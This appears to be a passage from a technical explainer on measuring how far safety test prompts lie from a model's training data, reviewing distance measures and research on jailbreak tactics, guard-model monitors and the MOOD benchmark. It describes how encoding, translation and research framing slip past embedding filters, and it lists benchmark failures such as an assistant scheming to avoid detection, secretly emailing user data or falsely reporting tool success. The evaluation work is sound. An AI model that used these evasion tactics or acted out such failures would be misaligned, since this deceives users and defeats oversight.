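Splitting helps less when the wrapper changes the request itself, for instance by presenting it as research or education. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a paper on an embedding-based prompt filter, describes such framing as moving a harmful prompt into the region between the harmful and harmless clusters. The prompt then lies farther from the harmful training examples, even though the user wants the same thing.

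The measured distance between a prompt and its translation depends mainly on the encoder. One trained only on English can't be expected to place C, the Swahili version, near the original. Even a multilingual encoder may place the two some distance apart because the language differs. An evaluator can measure this effect by translating a hundred training prompts into Swahili and computing the cosine similarity between each translation and its original. If the typical similarity is 0.75, then a Swahili test prompt that scores 0.75 against its nearest training prompt may well be a plain translation of it.

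Encoded text is easier to handle if someone notices it. Base64, for example, rewrites any text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and most sentence encoders will capture little about it except that the string is unusual. *Reflex-Guard* decodes such prompts before scoring them. An evaluator who wants to know whether the *request* is new should also decode the prompt before measuring distance, and report separately that the encoding is new if the training data contain no examples of it.

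### What a large search found in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues show that embedding search can work on a large scale, but that its results need checking. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, which took about two days on eight high-end processors. Then they computed the cosine similarity between every training item and every item in four tests of reasoning and programming.

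Problems with a high cosine similarity were often not duplicates. For two of the tests, MBPP (short Python problems) and CodeForces (competitive programming), the researchers took matches from the top 0.1% by cosine and asked a language model whether each was a semantic duplicate. A training problem counted as a duplicate if solving it would be enough to solve the test problem, even if it asked for more. The share of duplicates was near zero at the low end of these matches and reached 60–85% above a cosine of 0.8, so 15–40% of even the closest matches were different problems. For MBPP, 40% of all matches in the top 0.1% were duplicates.

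Every MBPP problem and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate among their 100 closest matches in each training dataset. For CodeForces, the single closest match was a duplicate only 28% of the time, so checking that match alone would have missed most of the problems with duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because they searched little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates that people had identified. But false positives can inflate an "at least one in 100" figure. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, and its errors were independent, 63% of test items would get at least one false duplicate. A stronger model therefore reviewed the pairs the first judge had flagged. False positives cannot easily explain the MBPP result, because so many of its matches were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure depends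 more on the judge.

They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a test and measured its accuracy on both halves. The results were clearest on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, for which they wrote the duplicates themselves.

| Training on | Accuracy on the *other* half of MuSR |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 66% |
| Exact copies of the first half | 87% |
| Semantic duplicates of the first half | 86–88% |
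| The most similar training texts that are not duplicates | 65–69% |

The model improved as much on mysteries it had not seen as on those it had. A nearest-neighbour search would classify an unseen mystery as new if the training data contained none of its duplicates, but training on duplicates of *other* mysteries from the same test was enough to raise the score. Accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles did not change, but this is a weak check because the model was close to guessing on them.

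The gain persisted at a more realistic level of duplication. With four duplicates of each first-half mystery among 10,000 training examples, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell.

The other tests gave more mixed results. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy by 7 points on the unseen half, and also raised it on a related programming test. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered duplicates lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Training on similar texts that were *not* duplicates brought no substantial gain on any of the three tests.

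This is good evidence that a high cosine matters mainly when the two texts pose the same problem. The finding may not carry over to refusals, because none of these benchmarks is a safety test. Solving a mystery or writing a program requires a specific answer, while a model can give much the same refusal to thousands of requests. Training on a request about car locks might therefore help a model refuse one about door locks, even though the two aren't duplicates.

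### When a harder test looks familiar

Distance in topic also does not always predict difficulty. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of training a model to follow instructions and behave safely. Unusually, they compared average prompt embeddings to check whether their out-of-distribution tests differed from the training data.

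| Test set | Similarity to the training data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test set, from the same source as the training data | 0.134 |
| AlpacaEval, a general instruction test | 0.079 |
| Harder instructions, built from prompts in the ordinary data | 0.150 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.023 |

The harder instructions scored as *more* similar to the training data than the ordinary test set. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that this method does not capture the difference. The subjects were the same, and an average embedding mostly reflects subject matter. Using nearest neighbours instead would probably not have helped, since the harder prompts were developed from ordinary ones and would still lie close to them. The same could happen with a safety test built by making familiar harmful requests more persuasive.

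It is less clear that the embeddings missed something that affected the models' accuracy. The models matched or beat the reference answers on factual accuracy about as often on the harder set as on the ordinary one, but 10 to 19 percentage points less often on AlpacaEval.

Two large samples from the same source have nearly the same average embedding, so the cosine between their averages should be close to 1, not 0.134. The reported values are probably dot products of averages not rescaled to length 1, which makes them equal to the mean cosine over all pairs. If so, 0.134 is the baseline from the ordinary test set, and the other values are meaningful only relative to it.

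Janiak and colleagues reported this check for the instruction tests but not for their safety tests. For the safety tests, they trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and treated two other datasets of harmful prompts as out-of-distribution, though they conceded that such datasets are hard to tell apart because each aims to cover many kinds of harm. The starting model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 17% of the test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and 91% of those from DataAdvisor, one of the other two datasets. Distance from the safety data can't explain this difference, because the model had not yet been trained on any. Part of the reason may be that Janiak and colleagues kept only those PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts for which both recorded replies were safe. Without the starting model's scores, a reader could easily have mistaken a difference in the prompts for a failure to generalise.

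## How are two whole sets of prompts compared?

A nearest-neighbour search gives each test prompt its own distance, and the evaluator then has to combine these distances. Another approach is to compare the test set and the training set as wholes. This gives a single number that shows whether the two sets have the same overall make-up, but not whether the training data contain something close to each test prompt.

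A small example makes this clearer. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with half the training prompts at (−1, 0) and the other half at (1, 0). The first half might be about picking locks and the second about malware. Now consider three test sets:

- **Middle:** every prompt lies at (0, 0). These might be about hacking electronic locks.
- **Split:** half the prompts lie at (−1, 0) and half at (1, 0), just like the training data.
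- **One-sided:** every prompt lies at (1, 0), so the whole test is about malware.

Every Middle prompt is at distance 1 from its nearest training prompt, while every prompt in Split and One-sided is at distance 0. If "new" means unlike anything in the training data, only Middle is new, but most set-level measures don't identify it as new.

### Comparing averages

Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the embeddings of the training prompts and *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ those of the test prompts. The mean pairwise cosine is

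(1/*nm*) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ).

If all the embeddings have length 1, this equals *x̄* · *ȳ*, the dot product of the two average embeddings. The centroid distance is the straight-line distance between the same two averages, ‖*x̄* − *ȳ*‖, and its square is

‖*x̄*‖² + ‖*ȳ*‖² − 2 *x̄* · *ȳ*.

The first two terms reflect how similar the prompts within each set are to one another. Two identical sets therefore always have a centroid distance of 0, but their mean pairwise cosine could be 0.1 or 0.7, depending on how similar the prompts in the set are. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts and found an average text similarity of 0.545 between datasets. This figure is hard to interpret without the average similarity within a dataset, which was 0.635.

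Both measures depend only on the averages. Middle and Split have the same average as the training data, so their centroid distance is 0, even though one set is entirely new and the other entirely familiar. The pairwise measure can't separate them either. (A point at (0, 0) has no direction and so no cosine, but the dot products average 0 for both sets.)

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the average nearest-neighbour similarity, which is found by taking each prompt's highest cosine similarity with any prompt in the other dataset and averaging these maxima. Prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, scored 0.61 against HH-RLHF, another public dataset, which is the same score HH-RLHF received against itself. By this measure, BeaverTails prompts are no newer to a model trained on HH-RLHF than more HH-RLHF prompts would be.

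As with single prompts, the baseline has to come from the reference set. HH-RLHF and the SEAS training set scored 0.37 against each other, far below HH-RLHF's 0.61 with itself but only slightly below the SEAS set's 0.41 with itself. SEAS prompts would therefore be unlike the training data of a model trained on HH-RLHF, while HH-RLHF prompts would be fairly ordinary for a model trained on the more varied SEAS data. An average of maxima normally depends on the direction of the comparison, but the paper gives 0.3699 both ways, so the researchers may have computed it only once.

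### Comparing distributions

Some measures also account for how the prompts are spread out. Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) surveyed a dozen of them in *Domain Divergences* and found that no single one best predicted how much a model's performance drops on new text.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a function *k*(*a*, *b*), called a kernel, that is large when two embeddings are close. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

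MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*),

where the means run over pairs of training prompts, pairs of test prompts and mixed pairs.

For the Middle set with σ = 1, two random training prompts coincide half the time and lie 2 apart half the time, so the first mean is (1 + 0.135)/2, or about 0.568. The Middle prompts all coincide, so the second mean is 1. Every mixed pair lies 1 apart, so the mixed mean is 0.607. MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355, and MMD is about 0.60. MMD is 0 for the Split set, so it distinguishes the two sets, which the centroid distance could not do.

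The MMD depends on σ, which sets how far apart two embeddings must be before the kernel treats them as different. With σ = 10, the kernel treats all the points in the example as almost identical, and the MMD of Middle falls to 0.009. With a very small σ, the kernel is close to 0 for any two prompts that aren't near-copies, so even paraphrases count as entirely different. A common compromise is to set σ to the median distance between prompts.

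The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other:

W = the smallest possible value of Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ ‖*x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖,

where γᵢⱼ is the share of the total that moves from *x*ᵢ to *y*ⱼ. To turn the training data into Middle, every prompt has to move a distance of 1, so W = 1. To turn them into One-sided, half the prompts have to move a distance of 2 and the rest can stay, so W is again 1. The Wasserstein distance gives the same value to a test in which every prompt is new and a test in which every prompt matches the training data.

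All these estimates are noisy when the samples are small. Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, drew 20 texts from each dataset, which gives 400 pairs but only 20 independent texts per side. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues used 1,000 sentences and averaged three runs for MMD and Wasserstein distance. A simple check is to split the training data randomly in half and measure the distance between the halves, which gives the effective zero for samples of that size.

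### Comparing word frequencies

An evaluator can also compare how often each word or n-gram occurs in the two sets. If *P*(*w*) is the frequency of the n-gram *w* in the test set and *Q*(*w*) its frequency in the training data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) log [*P*(*w*)/*Q*(*w*)].

This is undefined, or infinite, if the test contains even one n-gram that never occurs in the training data, which nearly always happens with longer n-grams. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both sets with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

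JS = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*).

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for sets with no n-grams in common.

Like other measures of word overlap, it is easy to check but handles translations and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones badly. Single-word frequencies also ignore word order and which words occur together. If one set contained questions about harmless uses of knives and dangerous uses of bleach, and the other contained questions about dangerous uses of knives and harmless uses of bleach, their single-word frequencies could be identical.

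### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

If two sets of prompts really come from the same source, nobody should be able to tell which set a prompt came from. The proxy A-distance, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proposed, puts a number on this. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the procedure. The evaluator labels every training prompt 0 and every test prompt 1, trains a classifier on some of them to predict the label, and measures its error *e* on the rest. The distance is

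2(1 − 2*e*).

A classifier that can only guess has *e* = 0.5, so the distance is 0. An error of 0.1 gives a distance of 1.6, and a perfect classifier gives 2. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues print the formula without the outer 2, so in their version an error of 0.1 gives 0.8.

The proxy stands in for a quantity called the H-divergence, where H is the family of classifiers that the evaluator allows:

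*d*_H = 2 × the largest value, over all η in H, of |Pr(η = 1 on training prompts) − Pr(η = 1 on test prompts)|.

The distance therefore depends on the family of classifiers. In the example, a classifier that divides the plane with one straight line can't isolate Middle, because Middle lies between the two training clusters. At best, it separates Middle from one cluster and misclassifies the other, which gives an average error of 0.25 and a distance of 1. A classifier that can draw a band around the centre makes no errors, which gives a distance of 2.

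| Measure | Middle | Split | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Centroid distance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Proxy A-distance, straight line | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Proxy A-distance, any shape | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Of the set-level measures, only the proxy A-distance with a flexible classifier ranks Middle as the furthest. MMD and the centroid distance rank One-sided as further away than Middle, although all of One-sided's prompts coincide with training prompts. Safety tests often concentrate on one kind of harm, so a malware test, for example, could look far from a broad safety dataset merely because it leaves out the other subjects.

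Unequal set sizes can distort the proxy A-distance. With 10,000 training prompts and 100 test prompts, a classifier that always answers "training" is wrong only 1% of the time, and the formula gives 1.96. Sampling equally from both sets or averaging their error rates corrects this. Sampling error also matters, because the formula multiplies any mistake in *e* by four. If the evaluator checks the classifier on only 100 prompts, random guessing could produce an error rate of 0.4, which gives a distance of 0.4.

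The hardest problem is that the classifier may tell the two sets apart by length or formatting alone. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared five safety datasets. Three had median prompt lengths between 55 and 136 characters, while the other two, including WildGuardMix, had medians over 700. Suppose 90% of the prompts in a test set are shorter than 300 characters and 90% of those in the training data are longer. A rule that only counts characters then has an error of 0.1 and gives a distance of 1.6, even if both sets contain the same requests.

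Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source dataset from features of a language model's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Some of the clues it used were formatting, such as the layout of emails. This classifier chose among many datasets, so its error can't be used in the formula above, which is for two. A classifier can be this accurate even when the gap in average similarity is modest (0.635 against 0.545), because it can rely on a few consistent clues that hardly affect cosine similarity.

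The features that identify a prompt's source dataset apparently overlap with those that indicate harm, so an evaluator can't simply remove them. Fomin tried this with a detector of malicious prompts, removing the 16 directions in its activations that best predicted the dataset. On datasets the detector had not seen, average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, with a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset and a loss of 34.4 on another. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

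A more practical check is to train a second classifier only on length, punctuation and layout. If it separates the sets nearly as well as the main classifier, the measured distance could be entirely due to style. Matching the prompts by length and rewriting them in one format before the comparison would also reduce the effect of style.

### What a small distance guarantees

The theory behind the proxy A-distance connects it to errors. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied rules that label examples from one source and then face another. Here, a rule *h* labels a prompt as one to refuse or one to answer. If E_train(*h*) and E_test(*h*) are its error rates on the two sets, then

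E_test(*h*) ≤ E_train(*h*) + ½*d* + λ.

The distance *d* is similar to the H-divergence but is defined over pairs of rules. It is twice the largest gap, for any pair, between how often the two rules disagree on training prompts and how often they disagree on test prompts. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, E_train(*h\**) + E_test(*h\**), that any single rule *h\** in the family can achieve on the two sets. Working from finite samples adds another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

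The proof is short:

1. If *h* mislabels a test prompt, then either *h\** mislabels it too or the two rules disagree on it. So E_test(*h*) is at most E_test(*h\**) plus the rate at which they disagree on test prompts.
2. By the definition of *d*, that rate is at most ½*d* higher than the rate at which they disagree on training prompts.
3. Two rules can disagree on a training prompt only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at most E_train(*h*) + E_train(*h\**) of the time.

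Adding these up gives the bound.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. If a model makes errors on 2% of its training prompts and *d* is 1.6, the bound guarantees only that the test error is at most 82% plus λ. A high failure rate is therefore possible when the distance is large, but the bound doesn't predict one.

A small distance isn't enough either, because λ can be large when the definition of a harmful request changes. Suppose a developer changes its policy so that a model should now answer a fifth of the requests it was trained to refuse. If the test uses the same prompts as the training data with the new labels, every distance between the two sets of prompts is 0. But any rule will misclassify each relabelled prompt in one of the two sets, so λ is 0.2, and a model that learned the old policy perfectly fails 20% of the test.

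An embedding can also create this problem by discarding the detail that decides the label. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with numbers instead of text. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is "yes" above −0.5. The test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is "yes" below 1.5. A single rule, "yes" between −0.5 and 1.5 and "no" elsewhere, labels both sets correctly.

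Adding 1 to each training input and subtracting 1 from each test input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so any distance between them is 0. But "yes" now means above 0.5 in the training data and below 0.5 in the test. Every rule that uses only the new numbers is right about one set exactly where it is wrong about the other, so its error rates on the two sets add up to 1. The transformation therefore raises λ from 0 to 1.

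An encoder that placed "my neighbour's door" and "my own door" at the same point would do something similar to lock prompt B. A test set of such harmless lookalikes would be at distance 0 from the harmful training prompts, and no rule based on the embeddings could label both sets correctly. The tested model might still label them correctly, because it takes the words themselves as input. Zhao and colleagues give an even simpler case, a useless encoder that sends every text to the same point and so makes all distances 0.

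*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that reducing the divergence may not help when no rule has a low error on both sets. Estimating λ requires correct labels for the test prompts, which safety evaluators usually have. They can train one classifier on labelled prompts from both sets and add up its error rates on held-out prompts from each. Both sets need to include harmless and harmful prompts. Otherwise, a rule that refuses everything makes λ equal to 0.

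### Counting the clusters that training data reach

Cluster coverage is easier to interpret than a single distance because it shows which parts of a test have nothing nearby in the training data. The evaluator pools the embeddings of all test and training prompts and sorts them into clusters with an algorithm such as *k*-means. *k*-means assigns each embedding to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its assigned embeddings, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Coverage is the fraction of clusters containing test prompts that also contain training prompts.

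With *k* = 3, Middle forms a cluster of its own and its coverage is 0%, while Split and One-sided have 100%. But with *k* = 2, the Middle prompts have to join one of the training clusters, and their coverage jumps to 100%. At the other extreme, if every distinct prompt has its own cluster, only exact copies count as covered. An evaluator should therefore try several values of *k* and repeat the calculation with held-out training prompts in place of the test, as in these invented results:

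| Number of clusters | Clusters with test prompts | Of these, with training prompts too | Coverage of the test | Coverage of held-out training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 40 | 34 | 85% | 100% |
| 500 | 220 | 99 | 45% | 92% |

The last row shows that the training data miss many specific subjects in the test, and the held-out prompts show that small clusters explain only a little of this gap. Reporting only the first row would suggest that the training data cover the whole test. Requiring a minimum number of training prompts per cluster also helps, because otherwise a single stray training prompt would make a cluster of 300 test prompts count as covered.

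Bennion and colleagues compared the five safety datasets by clustering their prompts. They embedded the prompts, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, and ran *k*-means. Two standard ways of choosing *k* gave five and six clusters, and they chose six, partly because an existing list of harms led them to expect a higher number. GretelAI's prompts were concentrated in privacy and WildGuardMix's in self-harm. The clusters show which subjects each dataset emphasises, but with only six, nearly any broad test set would seem covered.

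They judged the clusters with the silhouette score, (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is a prompt's average distance to its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and they got 0.47, which means the groups were fairly distinct. But clusters can look cleaner in two dimensions than in the original embeddings, and the differences in length may also have shaped them. UMAP is also partly random. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which used it to group the risk categories of several safety datasets, notes that the clusters can vary between runs, so repeating the analysis with different random seeds is worthwhile.

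Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues used the same score to test whether each dataset forms its own cluster. In three ordinary language tasks, most scores were at or slightly below 0, meaning that many texts were at least as close to another dataset as to their own. They recommend clustering the texts to find the real domains instead of assuming that each dataset is one. Similarly, a new source and a new name are not enough to make a safety test set OOD.

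### Measuring how typical a prompt is

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses neighbourhoods differently. Its system, T3, tries to detect harmful prompts without any harmful examples, by measuring how far each prompt is from a reference set of about 40,000 safe texts from three public collections of instructions.

Around each safe text, T3 draws a ball just large enough to reach its *k* nearest neighbours among the safe texts. It draws a similar ball around each new prompt, reaching that prompt's *k* nearest neighbours among the other new prompts. It then computes four statistics:

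- Precision is 1 if the prompt lies inside the ball of at least one safe text, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of safe texts whose balls contain the prompt, divided by *k* times the number of safe texts.
- Recall is the share of all the safe texts that lie inside the prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the prompt's own ball contains at least one safe text, and 0 otherwise.

The balls are small where safe texts are dense and large where they are sparse, so the distance that counts as "close" varies by region, unlike with a fixed cosine threshold. T3 computes the four statistics with three encoders and combines the 12 numbers into one score using a model fitted only to safe text. As defined, recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch, so the same prompt could get a different score in a different batch.

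The table gives results for one version of T3. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random safe one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many safe prompts T3 wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

| Source of the harmful texts | AUROC | Safe prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
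| OffensEval (offensive language) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

T3 works extremely well on offensive language but hardly better than guessing on XSTest, probably because XSTest's unsafe prompts are so close to ordinary questions that they have safe neighbours. Harmful requests don't have to be unusual, and the XSTest results are hard to reconcile with Ganguly and colleagues' argument, taken as a general rule, that adversarial prompts must deviate from typical language to work.

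The harmful and safe texts in the comparison also came from different sources. The harmful ones came from each benchmark and the safe ones from the same collections as the reference set, so T3 could do well partly by distinguishing tweets from instructions. The difference in source doesn't fully explain the results, because two versions of T3 wrongly flagged only 22% and 25% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

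T3's scores don't directly measure distance from safety training data, because its reference set contains only safe text. A prompt far from ordinary instructions may be very close to the harmful requests that a model learned to refuse. But an evaluator could compute the same four statistics with the safety training data as the reference set.

### Coverage of tactics instead of topics

Embedding clusters mostly reflect subject matter, while many jailbreaks differ in how they disguise a request. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, measured coverage of these tactics. They extracted 16,901 "skills", such as presenting a request as academic work, from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. Many skills were variations on the same idea, so they built a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, or primitives.

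To find out whether new attacks use new tactics, the researchers built the dictionary only from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024 and tried to reconstruct the skills in later ones. On average, reconstructing a later skill took only about five to seven primitives. The reconstructions improved as the researchers added more attacks, but the improvement then levelled off, which suggests that later papers mostly recombined known tactics.

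This is reasonable evidence, though weaker than finding each later skill in the dictionary. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five items from a list of 397, so a combination may fit a skill fairly well without capturing what is new about it. The later attacks also span only about three months, and researchers who publish around the same time tend to build on the same earlier work.

Dabas and colleagues then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, on harmful requests disguised with combinations of primitives. This made the models more robust to attacks they had not seen, without a large increase in over-refusal. Robustness improved as the training covered more skills, and training on deeper combinations helped against more complex attacks.

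If combinations of topic and tactic matter, an evaluator should count them too. Suppose a test covers ten topics and eight tactics in all 80 combinations, and the safety training data include every topic and tactic but only 30 of the combinations. Coverage is then 100% by topic and by tactic, but 37.5% by combination.

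## What can the tested model's own activations and likelihoods reveal?

Word counts, sentence embeddings and lists of tactics give a test prompt the same distance from the training data regardless of which model is being tested. But a model that learned Swahili in pretraining may process lock prompt C much like the English original, while another may extract little from it. An outside encoder can't show which case applies to the tested model.

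The model provides two kinds of evidence: the probability it assigns to each token of a text, and the activations of each layer, which are lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The last layer's activations at the end of a prompt determine the probabilities for the first token of the reply. If two prompts have the same activations there, the model is equally likely to begin its reply with "Sorry" for both, even if an encoder places them far apart.

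### Perplexity

A language model computes the probability of a text *x* with *T* tokens by multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it:

p(*x*) = p(*x*₁) × p(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × p(*x*_T | *x*₁, …, *x*_T₋₁).

Perplexity turns this into an average per token:

perplexity = p(*x*)^(−1/*T*).

Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/3) = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

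Without the averaging, a text's probability depends mostly on its length, because each extra token lowers it. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used raw probability to tell short film-review sentences from long newsgroup posts, the familiar data. The AUROC was 0.008, so the ranking was almost perfectly backwards.

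Perplexity largely corrects for length, but a low value can still mean two different things. The text may resemble the data from the model's latest training, or it may simply be ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues separate these by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset):

S(*x*) = p_before(*x*) / p_after(*x*).

A high value means that *x* is new relative to the fine-tuning data. For example, suppose two texts both have a perplexity of 5 after fine-tuning, but the first had 20 before it and the second already had 5. The per-token ratio is 5/20 = 0.25 for the first text and 5/5 = 1 for the second, because only the first became more familiar through fine-tuning. On the newsgroup test, this ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 with Llama-7B.

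The ratio does less well on text that isn't natural language. With the same model, it reached 0.866 on spam text messages, while raw probability reached 0.960. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the deliberate misspellings in spam, which make it unlike the ordinary text that the earlier model represents. Some jailbreaks also use misspellings or codes, so an evaluator would be wise to report both scores.

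The ratio also performed poorly on short questions. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, scoring the question alone gave an AUROC of only 0.13 when the unfamiliar questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Scoring the model's answer instead raised it to 0.61. Scoring answers is poorly suited to refusals, because the score would then depend on whether the model refused.

### Mahalanobis distance

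To use activations, an evaluator runs every text in the reference set through the model and records one activation vector *h* for each. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text is

D(*h*) = √[(*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)],

where μ is the average of the reference vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. A prompt 10 units from the average along the first coordinate has D = 10/10 = 1. A prompt 5 units from the average along the second has D = 5/1 = 5. The second prompt is closer to the average in a straight line but far more unusual, because the reference texts vary much less along that coordinate.

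If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, ranking texts by this distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable their activations are. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) points out this connection but notes that activations do not always follow such a distribution.

The raw distance has to be compared with a baseline, because in *n* dimensions the reference texts themselves typically lie at a distance of about √*n*. With 3,600 dimensions, for example, a distance of 60 is ordinary. The evaluator also needs many more reference texts than dimensions. With fewer texts than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, and the evaluator would first have to reduce the number of dimensions or adjust the matrix.

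### Which data count as familiar

An activation distance depends on both the model's training data, which shape the activations, and the reference set, which determines μ and Σ. *TrajGuard* (2026) measures how far the activations of chat models lie from those for benign prompts, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) measures distance from a set of examples that the researchers trust. As with T3, distance from benign prompts is not distance from the safety training data. To measure distance from the safety training data, an evaluator has to compute μ and Σ from those data, including the harmful prompts.

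Using a single average for harmful and harmless prompts creates a further problem, because a prompt halfway between the two groups would lie at the centre and so appear close to the training data. A common variant, described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), computes a separate average for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one.

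A pretrained model's perplexity is relative to its pretraining data. Fine-tuning the model on safe conversations lowers its perplexity on similar conversations, but the general knowledge of language it gained in pretraining still affects the score.

### A benchmark with a known training set

Testing these scores requires failures that are new to the model. Such failures are hard to find for a commercial guard model because its training data is vast and mostly unpublished. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead trained their own guard models and deliberately left certain failures out of the training data. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

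The guard models were trained on 85,164 conversations. Feng and colleagues took the prompts from HH-RLHF and had a language model reply to them with a specified degree of harmful intent. A second model then scored how harmful each reply actually was, and these scores determined the labels "safe" and "unsafe". A separate set of 533,620 examples from Tülu 3 was available for training models to follow instructions.

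Seven test sets contain failures that the training data were supposed to lack:

- **Jailbreaks** use disguises such as codes and role play.
- **Missing tools** has an assistant that pretends to have a tool it lacks, or reports success after a tool returns an error.
- **Hidden tool use** has an assistant that secretly takes extra actions, such as emailing the user's data to somebody.
- **Insecure code** consists of programs with security holes.
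- **Scheming** has an assistant whose written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an intention to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy** consists of replies full of flattery.
- **Controlling** has an assistant that subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

In the last three sets, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts and only the replies are unusual, so a distance computed from prompts alone would make these sets look familiar. MOOD also differs from a refusal test because the guard model reads a finished conversation and fails if it doesn't flag an unsafe one.

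To check that the seven failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues wrote a description of each and asked a language model which conversations in a sample matched it. For extreme sycophancy, the model judged that 100% of the test conversations matched, compared with 0.3% of the guard models' training data and 0.7% of the Tülu 3 data. For jailbreaks, the training shares were 2.9% and 4.0%, respectively. The highest share in either training set was 7.8%, for controlling replies in the guard models' data.

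Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to judge errors and say the share is usually below 1%. But it was 1% or more for six of the 14 combinations of failure and training set. For the controlling failure, 7.8% of the whole training set would be about 6,600 conversations. Even if only a quarter of those matches were genuine, the guard models would have seen roughly 1,700 examples. Such leaks can badly distort a benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "OOD" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

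The audit also found test items with doubtful labels. One "sycophantic" reply only explains how to find a recipe for parmesan puffs, and one "jailbreak" is a question about a credit card refund that gets sensible advice. A guard model that did not flag these was arguably right.

This kind of audit checks for a named property, which cosine similarity and n-gram counts don't do directly. It works only if the evaluator can say beforehand what is supposed to be new. Feng and colleagues also compared length and reading level, and found that the test sets overlapped enough with the training data on both that neither would reveal the failures.

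### How much the scores helped

A guard model or novelty detector gives each conversation a score, and the developer must choose the score that triggers an alarm. Feng and colleagues set this threshold so that 1% of their 2,160 safe, familiar conversations exceeded it, which means it depended on about 22 conversations.

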